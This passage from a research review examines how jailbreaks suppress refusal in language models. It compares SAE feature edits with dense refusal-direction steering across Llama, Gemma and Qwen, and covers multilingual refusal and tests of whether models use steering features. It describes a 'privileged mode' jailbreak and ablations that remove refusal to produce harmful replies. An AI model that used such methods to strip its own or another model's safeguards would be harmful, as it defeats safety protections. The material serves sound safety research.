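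Choosing the best single change at each step doesn't guarantee the smallest possible set. Two changes that work only together may each have a slope close to zero, so the search can overlook both. LOCA may also list only one of two interchangeable features. The resulting explanation is a short set of changes that restores refusal, but it may omit some of what the jailbreak altered.

Kumar and Ahuja compared the estimated and actual effects of 28,000 patches in Llama. The correlation was 0.81, and the errors were largest at layer 3, the earliest layer they tested. LOCA takes about seven seconds to find 20 patches, while methods that rank only once take less than two.

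### Results on four models

The test prompts came from Kirch and colleagues' dataset. For each model, Kumar and Ahuja used pairs in which the model refused the plain request and the HarmBench classifier judged the jailbreak successful. The resulting mix of attacks is uneven because some rarely work.

In Llama-3.1-8B, LOCA needed about six changes on average to restore the refusal, and slightly more in some early layers. It succeeded on every pair from layer 7 of 32 onwards. The researchers had SAEs for only seven layers, the first two being layers 3 and 7, so full success could begin anywhere from layer 4 to layer 7.

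The other models needed changes at later layers, or more of them. In Gemma-3-27B, full success began at layer 38 of 62. LOCA generally restored refusal by layer 10 of 26 in Gemma-2-2B, with an average of 12 changes, and by layer 22 of 36 in Qwen3-8B, with an average of 10. The methods of Lee, Breck and Arditi and of Yeo and colleagues usually failed even after 20 changes.

Those earlier methods were designed to steer features on all prompt tokens, so Kumar and Ahuja had to adapt them. The adapted versions average the slope over tokens but use a separate gap for each token, then select 20 token-feature pairs at once. LOCA also has an advantage in the scoring, because it minimises a difference in first-token probabilities and the main test checks whether the first token matches the original refusal's first token.

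An ablation study in Gemma-2-2B supports the explanation that averaging and ranking only once make the earlier methods less effective. One variant of LOCA averaged the slopes over tokens and ranked the changes once. Another used a separate slope for each token but still ranked only once. The full method outperformed both variants on every measure.

Judging refusal by one token can give the wrong answer. A model can open with "I", as in "I cannot", and then provide the harmful answer. It can also open with "I" because the jailbreak asks for numbered sections and the first has a Roman numeral. Among the pairs that met the selection criteria, the plain request and the jailbreak produced the same first word in 10.0% of cases for Llama and 5.5% for Gemma-2-2B. In these cases the divergence may be close to zero from the start, leaving LOCA almost nothing to correct, and the test can record a success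 without a real refusal.

Kumar and Ahuja therefore also generated full replies for 50 Llama jailbreaks after making all 20 changes. At every layer, the HarmBench classifier classified fewer replies as successful jailbreaks with LOCA than with either earlier method. This makes the comparison between methods more convincing, though the average of six changes still depends on the first token.

With a jailbreak of 670 tokens and an SAE of more than 125,000 features, the search also covers over 80 million possible changes. Among so many, the best one may push the model towards the word "I" without having any normal role in refusal. Yeo and colleagues saw a milder version of this problem when they ranked features by attribution alone. Running the same search over an equal number of random directions would show how much the SAE contributes.

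### From the request to the chat template

Kumar and Ahuja recorded which tokens LOCA selected at layers 3, 7 and 15 in Llama and layers 5, 10 and 15 in Gemma-2-2B. The pattern was similar in both models.

| Depth | Position of the selected tokens | Type of token |
|---|---|---|
| Early | Mostly instruction tokens | No strong preference |
| Early-middle | No strong preference | No strong preference |
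| Middle | Mostly post-instruction tokens, with some instruction tokens | Mostly punctuation |

The instruction tokens include the whole jailbreak, not only the words of the harmful request, and LOCA's selections in the early layers did not favor words over punctuation. The result therefore shows that changes in those layers throughout the user's text can restore refusal, but it does not tie the effect specifically to the harmful words.

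Instruction tokens also far outnumber post-instruction tokens. Llama has only five post-instruction tokens, so in a prompt of 670 tokens a random choice would land on one of them less than 1% of the time. A selection made up mostly of instruction tokens could therefore still include post-instruction tokens far more often than chance would. Dividing each group's share of the changes by its share of the tokens would give a fairer comparison.

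The shift in the middle layers is harder to attribute to numbers, because LOCA concentrates its changes on a few positions. It also fits the way Zhao and colleagues separated harmfulness from refusal by token position. The shift to punctuation partly counts the same result again, since Kumar and Ahuja class every post-instruction token as punctuation. But some of the middle-layer changes they found fell on punctuation inside the instruction, so information about refusal may collect there too.

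Part of the shift would occur for any behaviour, because the first token of the reply comes from the last post-instruction position. A change at any other position can affect that token only through attention in later layers, and the deeper the patch, the fewer of those layers remain, until there are none after the final layer. The experiment's new finding is that the shift is already clear at layer 15 of Llama's 32. Repeating the search on a harmless choice, such as whether to answer in prose or as a list, would show whether refusal moves to the template unusually early.

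LOCA also searches each layer separately, so changes at layers 7 and 15 may restore the same signal at two points on its way through the model. The method doesn't test whether the changes at layer 7 produce those at layer 15. One could test this by patching the early tokens and measuring whether the features selected at layer 15 return to their values from the refused run. Success rises with depth, but a later patch also has less computation left to pass through and, after layer 3, a more accurate estimate of its effect. Full success from layer 7 therefore doesn't mean that Llama's refusal is determined at that layer.

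### One jailbreak examined at two layers

Kumar and Ahuja illustrate the method with a jailbreak in which the user tells Llama it is running in a privileged mode and then asks about acquiring firearms illegally. Two changes at layer 11 were enough to restore the refusal.

The first change raised a feature at the template token that introduces the assistant's turn. According to its top activating text, this feature is active there after requests involving violence, sexual content or crime. The second change lowered a feature at a punctuation mark in the instruction that is usually active after requests to write code. The divergence fell to 0.77 after the first change and to 0.04 after the second.

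Kumar and Ahuja infer that the jailbreak suppressed a refusal concept and made the request resemble a harmless programming task. The first inference is plausible, although a feature that is active after harmful requests could represent harm rather than refusal. The second relies more on the coding feature's label. LOCA changes the whole activation along a decoder vector, so that feature may not have been active at that punctuation mark.

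The explanation at layer 3 was longer and less clear. Its five changes reduced the divergence to 0.40. The first lowered a feature with no obvious pattern, at a word in a passage telling the model to invent answers when it lacks information. The next three lowered features associated with newsletters and website logins, and with full stops in descriptions of chemical companies. The last change restored the refusal, even though it raised a feature that is normally active after harmless questions.

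Kumar and Ahuja interpret most of these changes as removing signs of harmless text, but say they probably misinterpreted the last one. They also found that interpreting early layers was slow and error-prone. This seriously limits the search for where a jailbreak begins, because the clearest explanation comes from a layer where much of the relevant computation may already have happened.

Researchers could also use the method to test whether two jailbreaks work differently. The jailbreaks may produce different lists because they do, or because many sets of changes can restore a refusal. Korznikov and colleagues' results with random features make the second explanation credible. Applying the changes found for one jailbreak to the other would help distinguish the two explanations.

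### An English refusal feature in Japanese

Explanations of this kind also depend on a feature meaning the same thing in different prompts. A comparison of Gemma-2-2B-it's refusals in English, Japanese, Dutch and Spanish, posted on a research forum, gave reason to doubt this. The experiment measured how each feature's activity correlated with refusal on 200 JailbreakBench entries, translated by a language model. One feature predicted refusal in English (a coefficient of +0.98) but compliance in Japanese (−0.79). Dozens of other features that predicted refusal in English did so weakly or not at all in the other languages.

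The change of sign could come from chance or from the measurement. The English result had a p-value of 0.014. If all 16,000 features in the SAE varied across the prompts, about 220 would reach that level by chance, and most of those apparent effects would disappear with any new set of prompts, even in English. The judge was also given only the first 30 tokens of each reply. A reader pointed out that Japanese refusals may begin with a polite preamble, so the excerpt could end before the refusal and be counted as compliance. The SAE's location is also unclear, because the post gives it as the final layer in one place and layer 12 in another.

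Upadhyaya and Sikdar (2026) made a larger comparison in *When Safety Speaks a Language*, using three chat models and eight languages, though not Japanese. At every layer, they selected the five features that best predicted harmful replies and the five that best predicted harmless ones. In Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma 2 9B, languages shared the most features in the middle layers, while the features predicted harmfulness best in the late layers. In all three models, English shared the fewest features with other languages in the late layers.

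Lists of five features can differ for trivial reasons, because an SAE may contain many features that predict the outcome almost equally well. Comparing two sets of English prompts would show how much overlap to expect without a change of language. Upadhyaya and Sikdar also ablated the features that predicted harmful replies in Hindi. This reduced such replies in all three models, but it also made Llama and Qwen2.5-7B write less of their answers in Hindi. The edits left out the reconstruction error, which may account for some of the side effects.

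Work on translation gives another reason to test features by editing them. *Recurrence Is Not Enough* (2026) found 22 features in Gemma 2 that were active in four translation settings. Only one had a robust effect when amplified or ablated across other language pairs. A feature can therefore recur in several languages without playing the same role in each.

The dense refusal direction is much more stable. In *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) translated harmful and harmless requests into 13 languages, including Japanese. Removing the English refusal direction greatly increased compliance in every language where the models normally refused. Directions computed from German, Chinese or Thai requests had a similar effect. Because a direction is the sum of many features, it can stay much the same while the features that contribute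 to it change.

Wang and colleagues also offer a simpler explanation for weaker refusals outside English. The refusal directions are roughly parallel across languages, but the models separate harmful from harmless requests less clearly in non-English languages. Llama-3.1-8B, for example, complied with 25.0% of the harmful requests in Japanese and 1.9% in English. The signal may therefore have the same meaning in Japanese but be weaker.

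This stability has limits in languages where the model rarely refuses. *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (Ivanova, 2026) repeated the test on Qwen2.5-14B with Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik. The Belarusian direction worked well in most cases, but the Bashkir and Tajik directions had no reliable effect, even on requests in the same language. Before any edit, the model complied with 88% of harmful requests in Bashkir and 92% in Tajik, so there were few refusals from which to compute a direction.

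## July 2026: comparing feature sets with dense steering on equal terms

Across languages, the dense refusal direction stayed much the same while the features that predicted refusal changed. The main remaining argument for using features is that editing the right ones should change refusal while disturbing the rest of the model less than dense steering does. In July 2026, Luo and colleagues tested this. They count a set of features as localized only if editing it changes behaviour more, per unit of disturbance to the residual stream, than a fair dense alternative does.

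Their main model was the chat version of Gemma 2 9B, with an SAE of about 16,000 features at layer 20. To get a refusal direction, they took the average activation on harmful prompts that the model refused and subtracted the average on harmful prompts that it answered. Arditi and colleagues' original direction came from comparing harmful prompts with harmless ones.

Luo and colleagues ranked the features by how closely their decoder vectors aligned with this direction. They ablated sets of the top 50 to 3,200 features and counted how often the model answered prompts it had previously refused. The main results pool six random splits of the data, with 160 refused prompts in each.

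### Four ways to match two edits

Matching by effect means adjusting both edits until they produce the same share of harmful replies, then comparing how much each one disturbs the model and lowers its benchmark scores. Matching by size works the other way round. It holds the disturbance equal and compares the harmful replies. At one token, the size of a disturbance is

size = ‖h′ − h‖ / ‖h‖

In the toy case from the beginning, ablating the third feature moved h from (3.0, 1.0) to (2.1, −0.2). The change has length 1.5 and the original h has length 3.16, so the size is 1.5/3.16 = 0.47.

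Two edits of equal total size can still differ in where they act. Dense steering often covers every layer, while the feature ablation acts at one. If both edits have a total size of 0.2 and the dense edit is spread evenly over 40 layers, its size at each layer is only about 0.005. Matching by layer means applying dense steering only at the SAE's layer, which removes this difference.

Matching by subspace goes further by restricting the dense edit to directions that the ablated features could produce together. Luo and colleagues projected the refusal direction onto the space spanned by those features' decoder vectors and steered along the result. For example, projecting (0.6, 0.8) onto the single decoder vector (1, 0) gives (0.6, 0), which keeps 0.6 of the original length.

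### Replies that are both harmful and coherent

A reply counts as a success in these tests only if the judge, Llama Guard 3 1B, labels it unsafe and it passes an automatic coherence check. The check measures length, word variety, the proportion of letters and repeated phrases.

The second condition matters because the judge can label degenerate text unsafe. Ablating the largest feature set, 3,200 features or nearly a fifth of the SAE, left only 31% of Gemma's replies coherent. One person read 30 of the replies that the judge had labeled unsafe and the check had marked incoherent, and found that all 30 were degenerate text. The same person read 30 replies that met both conditions when a smaller feature set was ablated, and considered 25 of them harmful. Requiring both conditions therefore removes the worst errors but probably still overcounts harmful replies somewhat.

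Incoherence can also make a defence look better than it is. In *REINS*, Ding, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested several SAE methods for increasing refusal on harmful requests hidden in plausible tasks. Their version of O'Brien and colleagues' method cut harmful replies from 90.3% to 65.0% in a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 base model. Most of this apparent gain in safety came from broken text. Degenerate replies rose from 0.3% to 19.0%, while explicit refusals fell from 3.7% to 2.3%.

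Ding and colleagues did better by suppressing features that supported the harmful reply and, separately, strengthening features active during refusals. Harmful replies fell to 26.3%, refusals rose to 63.7% and only 2.7% of replies were degenerate. They compared this method only with other SAE methods, so the result doesn't show whether dense steering could do as well.

### How the lead in Gemma 2 9B reversed

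Luo and colleagues found feature ablation and all-layer dense steering about equally good when they matched the two edits by effect. The rates of harmful, coherent replies differed by at most 1.5 percentage points, well within the margin of error. When they matched the edits by size instead, feature ablation had a clear lead of 9.4, 10.4 and 6.6 points at three sizes. At the two smaller sizes, they detected no loss in general knowledge or mathematics. At the largest, the ablated model scored 3.4 points lower than the steered model on MMLU and 9.0 points lower on GSM8K.

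The lead disappeared once the dense edit also acted only at layer 20. The table shows the share of replies that were both harmful and coherent according to Llama Guard. The figures in brackets are from a second judge, the HarmBench classifier.

| Size of disturbance | Feature ablation | Dense, same layer | Dense, same layer and subspace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.16 | 13.5% (13.7%) | 17.0% (16.4%) | 14.2% (14.0%) |
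| 0.20 | 16.3% (14.9%) | 22.1% (20.3%) | 20.0% (15.7%) |
| 0.31 | 20.9% (14.5%) | 49.6% (38.2%) | 41.4% (29.1%) |

Feature ablation trailed same-layer steering by 3.4, 5.8 and 28.6 points. Its earlier lead therefore came largely from comparing an edit concentrated at one layer with one spread thinly over all layers. At the largest size, ablation also scored 12.2 points lower on GSM8K than same-layer steering.

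The subspace comparison is closer. The two edits are practically tied at the smallest size and, under the second judge, nearly tied at 0.20 as well. The restriction on the dense edit was also fairly loose. The projected direction kept 0.68, 0.75 and 0.84 of the refusal direction's length at the three sizes, but random subspaces of the same dimension would have kept roughly 0.33, 0.47 and 0.67.

After ablation, the HarmBench classifier labeled almost the same share of replies harmful at all three feature-set sizes. Ablating more features increased the disturbance but did not make the model carry out more harmful requests.

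### What the ranking decides in advance

The way Luo and colleagues ranked features favours dense steering in this comparison. They chose features for their similarity to the refusal direction, then compared them with that direction itself. Dense steering changes the activation only along this direction. Ablating features that are partly aligned with it also changes the activation in other directions, so it reproduces the effect of dense steering imperfectly.

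They used the same direction for both edits to isolate the effect of acting through features. They don't claim that the SAE discovered a safety concept by itself. The result is therefore good evidence against ablating features that imitate the refusal direction. It is weaker evidence against ablating features selected by attribution patching or by their response to jailbreaks, because those features might represent something that the refusal direction lacks.

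Ablation is also limited because it can only reduce a feature's contribution to zero, whereas a dense push can remove the refusal signal and then keep moving the activation in the opposite direction. This may be why the gap is small at first but so wide at 0.31.

Feature ablation and dense steering can disturb the harmful words or the chat template by quite different amounts even when their edits have the same average size. Ablation changes the activations at a token only if some of the chosen features are active there, while dense steering changes them at every token.

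### Larger leads without the same-layer test

In Llama-3.1-8B, feature ablation led all-layer dense steering by 30 to 38 percentage points at equal size, with little loss on the benchmarks. In Gemma 2 27B, the best feature set produced harmful, coherent replies 75% of the time. Luo and colleagues did not run the same-layer comparison on either model, and it had reversed the result in Gemma 2 9B, so these results don't yet show that the feature edits are localized.

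The Llama baseline also looks unusually weak. Dense steering produced harmful, coherent replies only 5.7% of the time, even at a disturbance of 0.77, more than twice that of any feature edit in the comparison. Luo and colleagues attribute this to the way Llama represents refusal, but Wang and colleagues had greatly increased the same model's compliance by removing a refusal direction. Dense steering may have worked badly here because the direction was computed from different prompts, or because it was applied as a push of fixed relative strength instead of being removed.

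Luo and colleagues did not test the two methods at the same edit size in the 27B model. The feature edits had sizes of about 0.28 to 0.30, while the smallest dense edit measured 0.60. That dense edit produced harmful, coherent replies 43% of the time, and the next larger one left only 16% of all replies coherent. A smaller dense edit might have done better. They also ran this model in a compressed 4-bit form that scored 12% on GSM8K before any edit, so they could not measure how much the edits harmed its reasoning.

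In the 27B model, edit sizes also unexpectedly fell slightly, from 0.301 to 0.275, as the feature sets grew, while harmful replies rose from 27% to 75%. The added features may have partly cancelled the others' contributions, or the different replies may have changed the average. Either way, the number of ablated features does not reliably indicate how much an edit disturbs the model.

### Two judges and a small model

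The results for the chat version of Gemma 2 2B most clearly show the risk of relying on one judge. At equal size, feature ablation beat all-layer dense steering by 6 to 17 points when Llama Guard was the judge. But the model's scores with feature ablation were lower than with dense steering, by 44 to 50 points on GSM8K and 12 to 19 points on MMLU.

The HarmBench classifier, which judges whether a reply carries out the harmful request, disagreed almost completely about the feature edits. Luo and colleagues measured the agreement with Cohen's kappa:

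κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. Chance agreement can be high. If one judge marks 48% of replies as harmful and the other marks 1%, they will agree on about 52% of replies even if their labels are unrelated.

| Edit | Llama Guard | HarmBench classifier | κ |
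|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, smaller feature set | 30.2% | 12.1% | 0.26 |
| Gemma 2 2B, medium feature set | 35.4% | 6.3% | 0.10 |
| Gemma 2 2B, larger feature set | 47.7% | 0.8% | 0.01 |
| Gemma 2 2B, dense steering | 42.3% | 36.3% | 0.46 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, largest feature set | 39.0% | 36.8% | 0.35 |

As the feature set grew, one judge reported more successful jailbreaks and the other reported fewer. All these replies had passed the coherence check, so that check cannot catch text that is readable enough to pass but doesn't answer the request. The two judges gave similar rates for the feature edits on Llama, which received prompts from the same source, so the prompts are unlikely to have caused the disagreement.

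This affects some earlier results more than others. Yeo and Prakash's work on Gemma 2 2B was less exposed to this error because they used the HarmBench classifier. Das and colleagues' layer map of a 2B model depends on a single judge's harm scores, and they did not test whether the edits damaged reasoning.

### Random sets and single features

In Gemma 2 9B, ablating a random set of features produced harmful, coherent replies 1.5% of the time, compared with 21.9% for an equally large set chosen by the ranking, so the choice of features clearly matters. But the random set damaged mathematical performance more, cutting the GSM8K score from 70.0% to 38.3%, while the ranked set cut it only to 65.7%. Editing sparse features can therefore do widespread damage. The MMLU score alone would not have shown this, because it hardly changed.

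The random control was much weaker in the 27B model. Its edit had a size of only 0.02, less than a tenth of the ranked edit's, presumably because few of the random features were active. It may have failed to produce harmful replies only because the edit was so small.

Luo and colleagues ablated the top-ranked features of Gemma 2 9B one at a time and found that no single feature acted as a switch for refusal. The most refusal-related feature was 1.83 standard deviations more active on refused prompts than on answered ones, but ablating it produced harmful replies at most 4% of the time. The average rate for the top features was below 0.2%.

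They conclude that control over refusal is spread across many features. The difference in activity between refused and answered prompts also shrinks quickly down the ranking, from an average of 0.53 standard deviations for the top 50 features to about 0.01 near the bottom of the largest set. The later features therefore have little connection to refusal but still add side effects. However, ablating one feature at a time can't rule out features that replace one another, as in the OR-gate example.

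Amplifying a single feature can have a larger effect. In *Look Before You Steer*, Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026) measured how strongly they had to amplify a feature to raise refusals by ten percentage points. Amplification produced that increase for 73 of 75 features at layer 20 in Gemma 2 9B, and for all 300 features at both layers tested in Llama-3.1-8B.

The effect is probably not very specific, since every feature worked. Khan and colleagues had preselected features that were active on safety-related prompts and could change the output, and they did not amplify random features for comparison. Their keyword classifier also detected only 57.5% of refusals. Even so, the results are compatible with Luo and colleagues' finding, because a feature can be sufficient for refusal without being necessary.

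### The scan from layer 10 to layer 30

Luo and colleagues repeated the ablation at five layers of Gemma 2 9B, using the same number of features each time. MMLU and GSM8K scores stayed close to normal at all five. The last column of the table divides the share of harmful, coherent replies by the size of the disturbance.

| Layer | Size of disturbance | Harmful and coherent replies | Replies per unit of size |
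|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.41 | 7.5% | 0.18 |
| 15 | 0.31 | 17.5% | 0.56 |
| 20 | 0.21 | 17.0% | 0.83 |
| 25 | 0.28 | 27.5% | 0.99 |
| 30 | 0.23 | 29.0% | 1.24 |

The raw rates are hard to compare because the disturbances differ so much in size. Dividing by size helps, but it assumes that doubling the disturbance doubles the effect. That did not hold in the matched tests at layer 20, where the ratio fell from about 0.84 at the smallest size to 0.67 at the largest. Dividing therefore makes layer 10, which had the largest disturbance, look somewhat worse than it should.

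The overall trend holds despite this objection. Editing layer 30 had more effect than editing layers 10, 15 and 25, even though the edit disturbed layer 30 less. The later layers tested were more sensitive to this kind of edit. Das and colleagues had found a weaker effect at layer 31 of the same model than at layers 9 and 20, but they amplified features tied to harmful words rather than ablating features aligned with refusal. The two methods probably act on different parts of the process.

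The scan has a same-layer comparison with dense steering only at layer 20, so it can't distinguish layers where the features work especially well from layers where any push against refusal works well. The SAEs may also fit the chat model less well at the other four layers, where only base-model SAEs exist. The scan ends at layer 30 of 42.

### Why CC-Delta gave a different answer

Assogba and colleagues had also compared features with dense steering at a single layer, and CC-Delta generally performed better. The two studies differ in almost every other way.

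| | Luo and colleagues | Assogba and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Aim of the steering | Remove refusal | Restore refusal during a jailbreak |
| Features selected for | Similarity to the refusal direction | Consistent change on the request's words inside a jailbreak |
| Edit | Set features to zero | Add a fixed amount to each feature |
| Dense alternative | Refused minus answered harmful prompts | Plain requests minus jailbreak prompts |
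| Held equal | Effect or size of disturbance | Maximum loss on each utility measure |
| Measure of success | Harmful and coherent replies | Safety score within that limit |

Luo and colleagues also tried adding refusal to Gemma 2 9B by amplifying their top-ranked features, and dense steering again did better, so the aim alone doesn't explain the disagreement. Without steering, the model answered 90.8% of the harmful prompts in this test. Amplifying features cut that to 17.3% at a disturbance of 0.24, but the GSM8K score fell from 70.0% to 51.3%. Dense steering needed a disturbance of 0.42 to reach a similar rate, 18.1%, but the GSM8K score fell only to 67.7%.

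This test shows why matching the two methods by the size of the change isn't enough. Features suppressed more harmful replies than dense steering when the changes were equally large, but they did more damage when both methods suppressed harmful replies equally. A smaller change to the residual stream can still disrupt something important. Luo and colleagues do not specify whether they applied the dense addition at one layer or at all of them, so the size comparison may have the same flaw as their first comparison.

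At the smallest disturbance, amplifying features hurt mathematics about three times as much as general knowledge. Assogba and colleagues measured MMLU, instruction-following and fluency but not mathematics, so they could have missed a similar decline in mathematics.

The selection rule is a more promising explanation. CC-Delta's features did not have to resemble a known refusal direction, so together they could form a better vector than the dense average. Assogba and colleagues derive the single vector that CC-Delta adds. If s is the fixed list of changes to the feature strengths, decoding the edited list and restoring the error gives

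h′ = D(z + s) + b + e = h + D s

The features' original strengths z drop out, and the vector D s is the same at every token. Assogba and colleagues confirmed this by computing the vector in advance and comparing the result with steering through the SAE. The activations differed by less than one part in a million on average, and skipping the SAE made the steering step 13 to 29 times faster.

CC-Delta's advantage may therefore come entirely from choosing a better vector, rather than from working in the sparse space. Luo and colleagues' ablation cannot be reduced to adding a fixed vector, because the amount it removes depends on how active each feature is at each token.

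The SAE may still be useful for making the choice, since token matching failed with dense steering. But dense edits can also be improved in other ways. Assogba and colleagues tested LinearAcT, which learns a separate scale and offset for each coordinate across all layers. In Qwen2.5-7B, it scored 68.8% on safety within the ten-point limit, less than two points behind CC-Delta and more than 11 points ahead of the simple dense vector. It did worse than the simple vector in both Gemma models, so no dense method matched CC-Delta in every model.

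A fairer test of the sparse space would compare CC-Delta's vector with a dense vector chosen just as carefully, such as one trained by gradient descent on the same prompts. It would match the two vectors by layer and effect, then compare how much each one harms several abilities, including mathematics.

### AxBench and its critics

The same dispute had begun with ordinary topics in January 2025, when Wu and colleagues published AxBench. They asked chat versions of Gemma 2 to follow an instruction while bringing in a concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. A judge model gave each reply three scores from 0 to 2, for including the concept, following the instruction and fluency. The overall score was the harmonic mean, which is zero if any of the three is zero, so a reply that repeated the concept endlessly but ignored the instruction scored zero.

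Prompting scored 0.894, difference-in-means 0.239 and SAE features 0.165, averaged over two layers in each of two models. Wu and colleagues chose the best strength for each method and concept, and they applied the dense and sparse methods at the same layer, which avoids the mismatch between steering one layer and steering all layers. But they used only one SAE feature per concept, and they acknowledge that poor automatic labels partly explain the low SAE score.

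Using labelled examples to choose the feature raised the concept detection score from 0.695 to 0.917, where 0.5 is chance, but the steering score fell slightly, from 0.165 to 0.157. This fits the distinction between input and output features.

Arad and colleagues, who drew that distinction, responded by filtering out features with low output scores. In Gemma 2 9B, their filtered features scored 0.546 at layer 20 and 0.470 at layer 31, compared with 0.191 and 0.140 in the original benchmark. The filter accounts for only part of this gain, because their own run without it also beat the original scores at both layers. They attribute that improvement to different instructions or an unstable judge. They did not rerun the dense baselines, whose scores might also have risen. Filtering also removes the concepts whose features work badly, so the average covers an easier set of concepts.

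Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) published a second reply, *Steering LLMs?*, in May 2026. They labelled features using the tags people had given posts on 11 Stack Exchange forums, kept the best matches, and tuned the steering strength separately for each feature. On several forums, the features scored about as well as LoRA, a light form of fine-tuning, had in the original benchmark. They still did worse than prompting.

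Prompting scores also rose, so the new concepts may have been easier. Jørgensen and Hansen started from features that matched a tag well, whereas someone who wants to control refusal has to start from the behaviour and find features for it. Their results show that an SAE contains some good steering features, but not that it has one for every behaviour of interest. They also describe feature steering as "controlled damage", more useful for research than for practical use.

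Researchers still use SAEs to build steering directions. *Right Token, Right Time* (November 2026) selects the features that are most active on examples of a target behaviour compared with neutral text, and combines their decoder vectors into one direction. The stated reason is that this direction should be less entangled with unrelated attributes than a difference-in-means vector. Like CC-Delta's vector, it needs to be tested against a well-chosen dense direction at the same layer.

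## By October 2026: whether the model uses the features that steer it

Comparing features with dense steering shows which edit works better, but not whether the model relies on those features when nobody edits it. Many of the searches pushed features to strengths that ordinary prompts never produce, and a large push can change a reply through computations that the model doesn't normally use. *Does the Model Use the Feature?* (Che and Li, October 2026) proposed tests to distinguish whether a feature can steer the model from whether the model uses it. Other studies show that the answer also depends on which SAE supplied the features.

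### Steering with a feature the model ignores

Suppose a model refuses a request whenever a score is above 5, and computes the score as

score = 2H + max(0, F − 10)

H is the model's harm signal. F is the strength of a feature that is more active on harmful requests because it responds to some of the words in them. On ordinary prompts, F never exceeds 4, so the second term is zero.

| Prompt and edit | H | F | Score | Reply |
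|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless, no edit | 0 | 1 | 0 | Answer |
| Harmful, no edit | 4 | 3 | 8 | Refusal |
| Harmless, F raised to 20 | 0 | 20 | 10 | Refusal |
| Harmless, F copied from the harmful prompt | 0 | 3 | 0 | Answer |
| Harmful, F copied from the harmless prompt | 4 | 1 | 8 | Refusal |

The feature passes two common tests because it separates harmful from harmless prompts and raising it makes the model refuse. But the last two rows show that changing F within its normal range has no effect on the reply.

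Overlap between directions can have the same result in a real model. If a decoder vector has a cosine similarity of 0.05 to a direction the model does use, adding 3 units of it moves the activation only 0.15 units along that direction, but adding 400 units moves it 20 units.

### Exchanging natural values between prompts

Che and Li test features at strengths that occur on ordinary prompts. They pair a prompt that produces a behaviour with a similar one that doesn't. To install a feature, they copy its value from the first prompt into the second, and to remove it, they copy its value from the second into the first. They divide each effect by the natural difference in behaviour between the two prompts, so a score of 1 means the feature accounts for the whole difference.

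In their third test, downstream rescue, the researchers make an edit at an early layer that changes both the feature and the behaviour. They then restore the feature at a later layer and measure how much of the behaviour returns. Installation tests whether the feature is sufficient to produce the behaviour, while removal and rescue test whether the model uses it. The researchers take the larger of the removal and rescue scores, because removal can miss a feature when others carry the same information.

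They mainly studied abstention, in which a chat model responds that it doesn't know something or can't answer. This behaviour isn't related to safety. Ferrando and colleagues had earlier found one feature in Gemma 2 2B for entities the model can recall facts about, such as films and cities, and another for entities it can't.

Steering with the unknown-entity feature raised abstention from 33.0% to 79.0% on 400 questions about unknown entities. Measured by phrase matching, the rate with steering would have been 92.3%.

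The effect almost disappeared at strengths the feature reaches naturally. On a new set of 400 questions, the feature's strength never exceeded 31.7 without edits. Setting it to 15.5, already high for this feature, changed abstention only from 37.0% to 38.5%, which is within the margin of error. Setting it to 117.8, the level reached in the steering experiment, raised abstention to 49.0%. The original effect may have been so much larger because that steering continued to the end of the prompt, while these edits changed only the last token of the entity's name.

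Another experiment used 500 pairs of questions that named the same entity in two ways, such as a video game's full title and its initials. Answers were 11.2 percentage points more accurate with the common name. Copying the entire residual stream from the common name's last token into the other prompt recovered 10.6 of those points, but copying only the known-entity feature changed accuracy by −0.2 points. The feature therefore did not carry the information that improved the answers, although that information was present at the same layer and token.

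| What was exchanged | Model | Installation | Removal | Rescue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown-entity feature | Gemma 2 2B | 0.12 | 0.07 | Not run |
| Known-entity feature | Gemma 2 2B | 0.05 | 0.20 | Not run |
| Dense known–unknown direction | Gemma 2 2B | 0.27 | 0.61 | 0.09 |
| Dense known–unknown direction | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.89 | 0.07 | 0.26 |
| 147 features for verb agreement | Pythia-70M | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.88 |

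None of the four single-feature results differs reliably from zero. The dense directions show that sufficiency and use can differ, and either can be the stronger. In Llama, installing the direction's natural value nearly reproduces abstention, but removing it hardly reduces abstention. In Gemma, removing it has a larger effect than installing it.

The verb-agreement features that Marks and colleagues identified show that SAE features can score highly on all three tests. But the set contained 147 features spread over six layers of a very small model, and the task was only to choose between a singular and a plural verb.

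The scores also depend on how the researchers set a feature's value in the model. The figures for verb agreement come from adding or subtracting decoder vectors. Che and Li also searched for a change that would make the SAE's encoder return almost exactly the requested strengths. This matched the features more closely, but installation fell to 0.80 and rescue to 0.56. Later layers take the residual stream as input, not the encoder's output, so a change that matches the requested strengths more closely can still work less well in the model.

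The unknown-entity feature has a related problem. The researchers had to add about 3.5 units along its decoder vector to raise its measured strength by one unit, so even reaching a natural strength required an unusually large change to the residual stream. A larger change should have been more likely to alter the reply, which makes the finding of small effects more convincing.

### What the tests mean for refusal features

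Refusal appears in this study only as a control. Che and Li computed a dense refusal direction for Gemma 2 2B from pairs of prompts that differed only in an instruction to answer or to refuse. They used no harmful requests or jailbreaks and tested no SAE features for refusal. They set the layer 15 activation along this direction, at the last prompt token, to its average value for refusals, which raised refusals by 29 percentage points on 100 prompts. So the method can detect an effect at natural values.

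The study therefore can't show whether models use their refusal features, but its tests help sort the earlier evidence. O'Brien and colleagues clamped features at high values, Das and colleagues amplified them, and Yeo and colleagues gave them negative strengths. All three experiments show that features can control refusal, but they are weak evidence that models use them. The ablations by Prakash and colleagues are stronger evidence, but setting hundreds of features to zero at once may create a combination that no prompt would produce.

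Kumar and Ahuja's LOCA method is closest to an installation test, since it copies values from a refused request into a jailbreak. The corresponding removal test would copy the jailbreak's values into the plain request and check whether the refusal disappears. If the refusal remained, LOCA's changes would be enough to restore refusal in the jailbreak, but there would be little evidence that the model needed them to refuse the plain request.

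### Necessity at different depths

A July 2026 study, *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, tested whether much simpler features are necessary for a model's output. Each feature is active on a single word and its variants, so the researchers know which output it should affect. The task involves word identity rather than safety.

They ablated each single-word feature and measured the change in the logit, the model's score, for that feature's word. For comparison, they ablated random features with similar activation strengths. In 178 of the 208 layers tested, across seven combinations of model and SAE suite, ablating the single-word features lowered their word's logit significantly more than ablating the random ones did.

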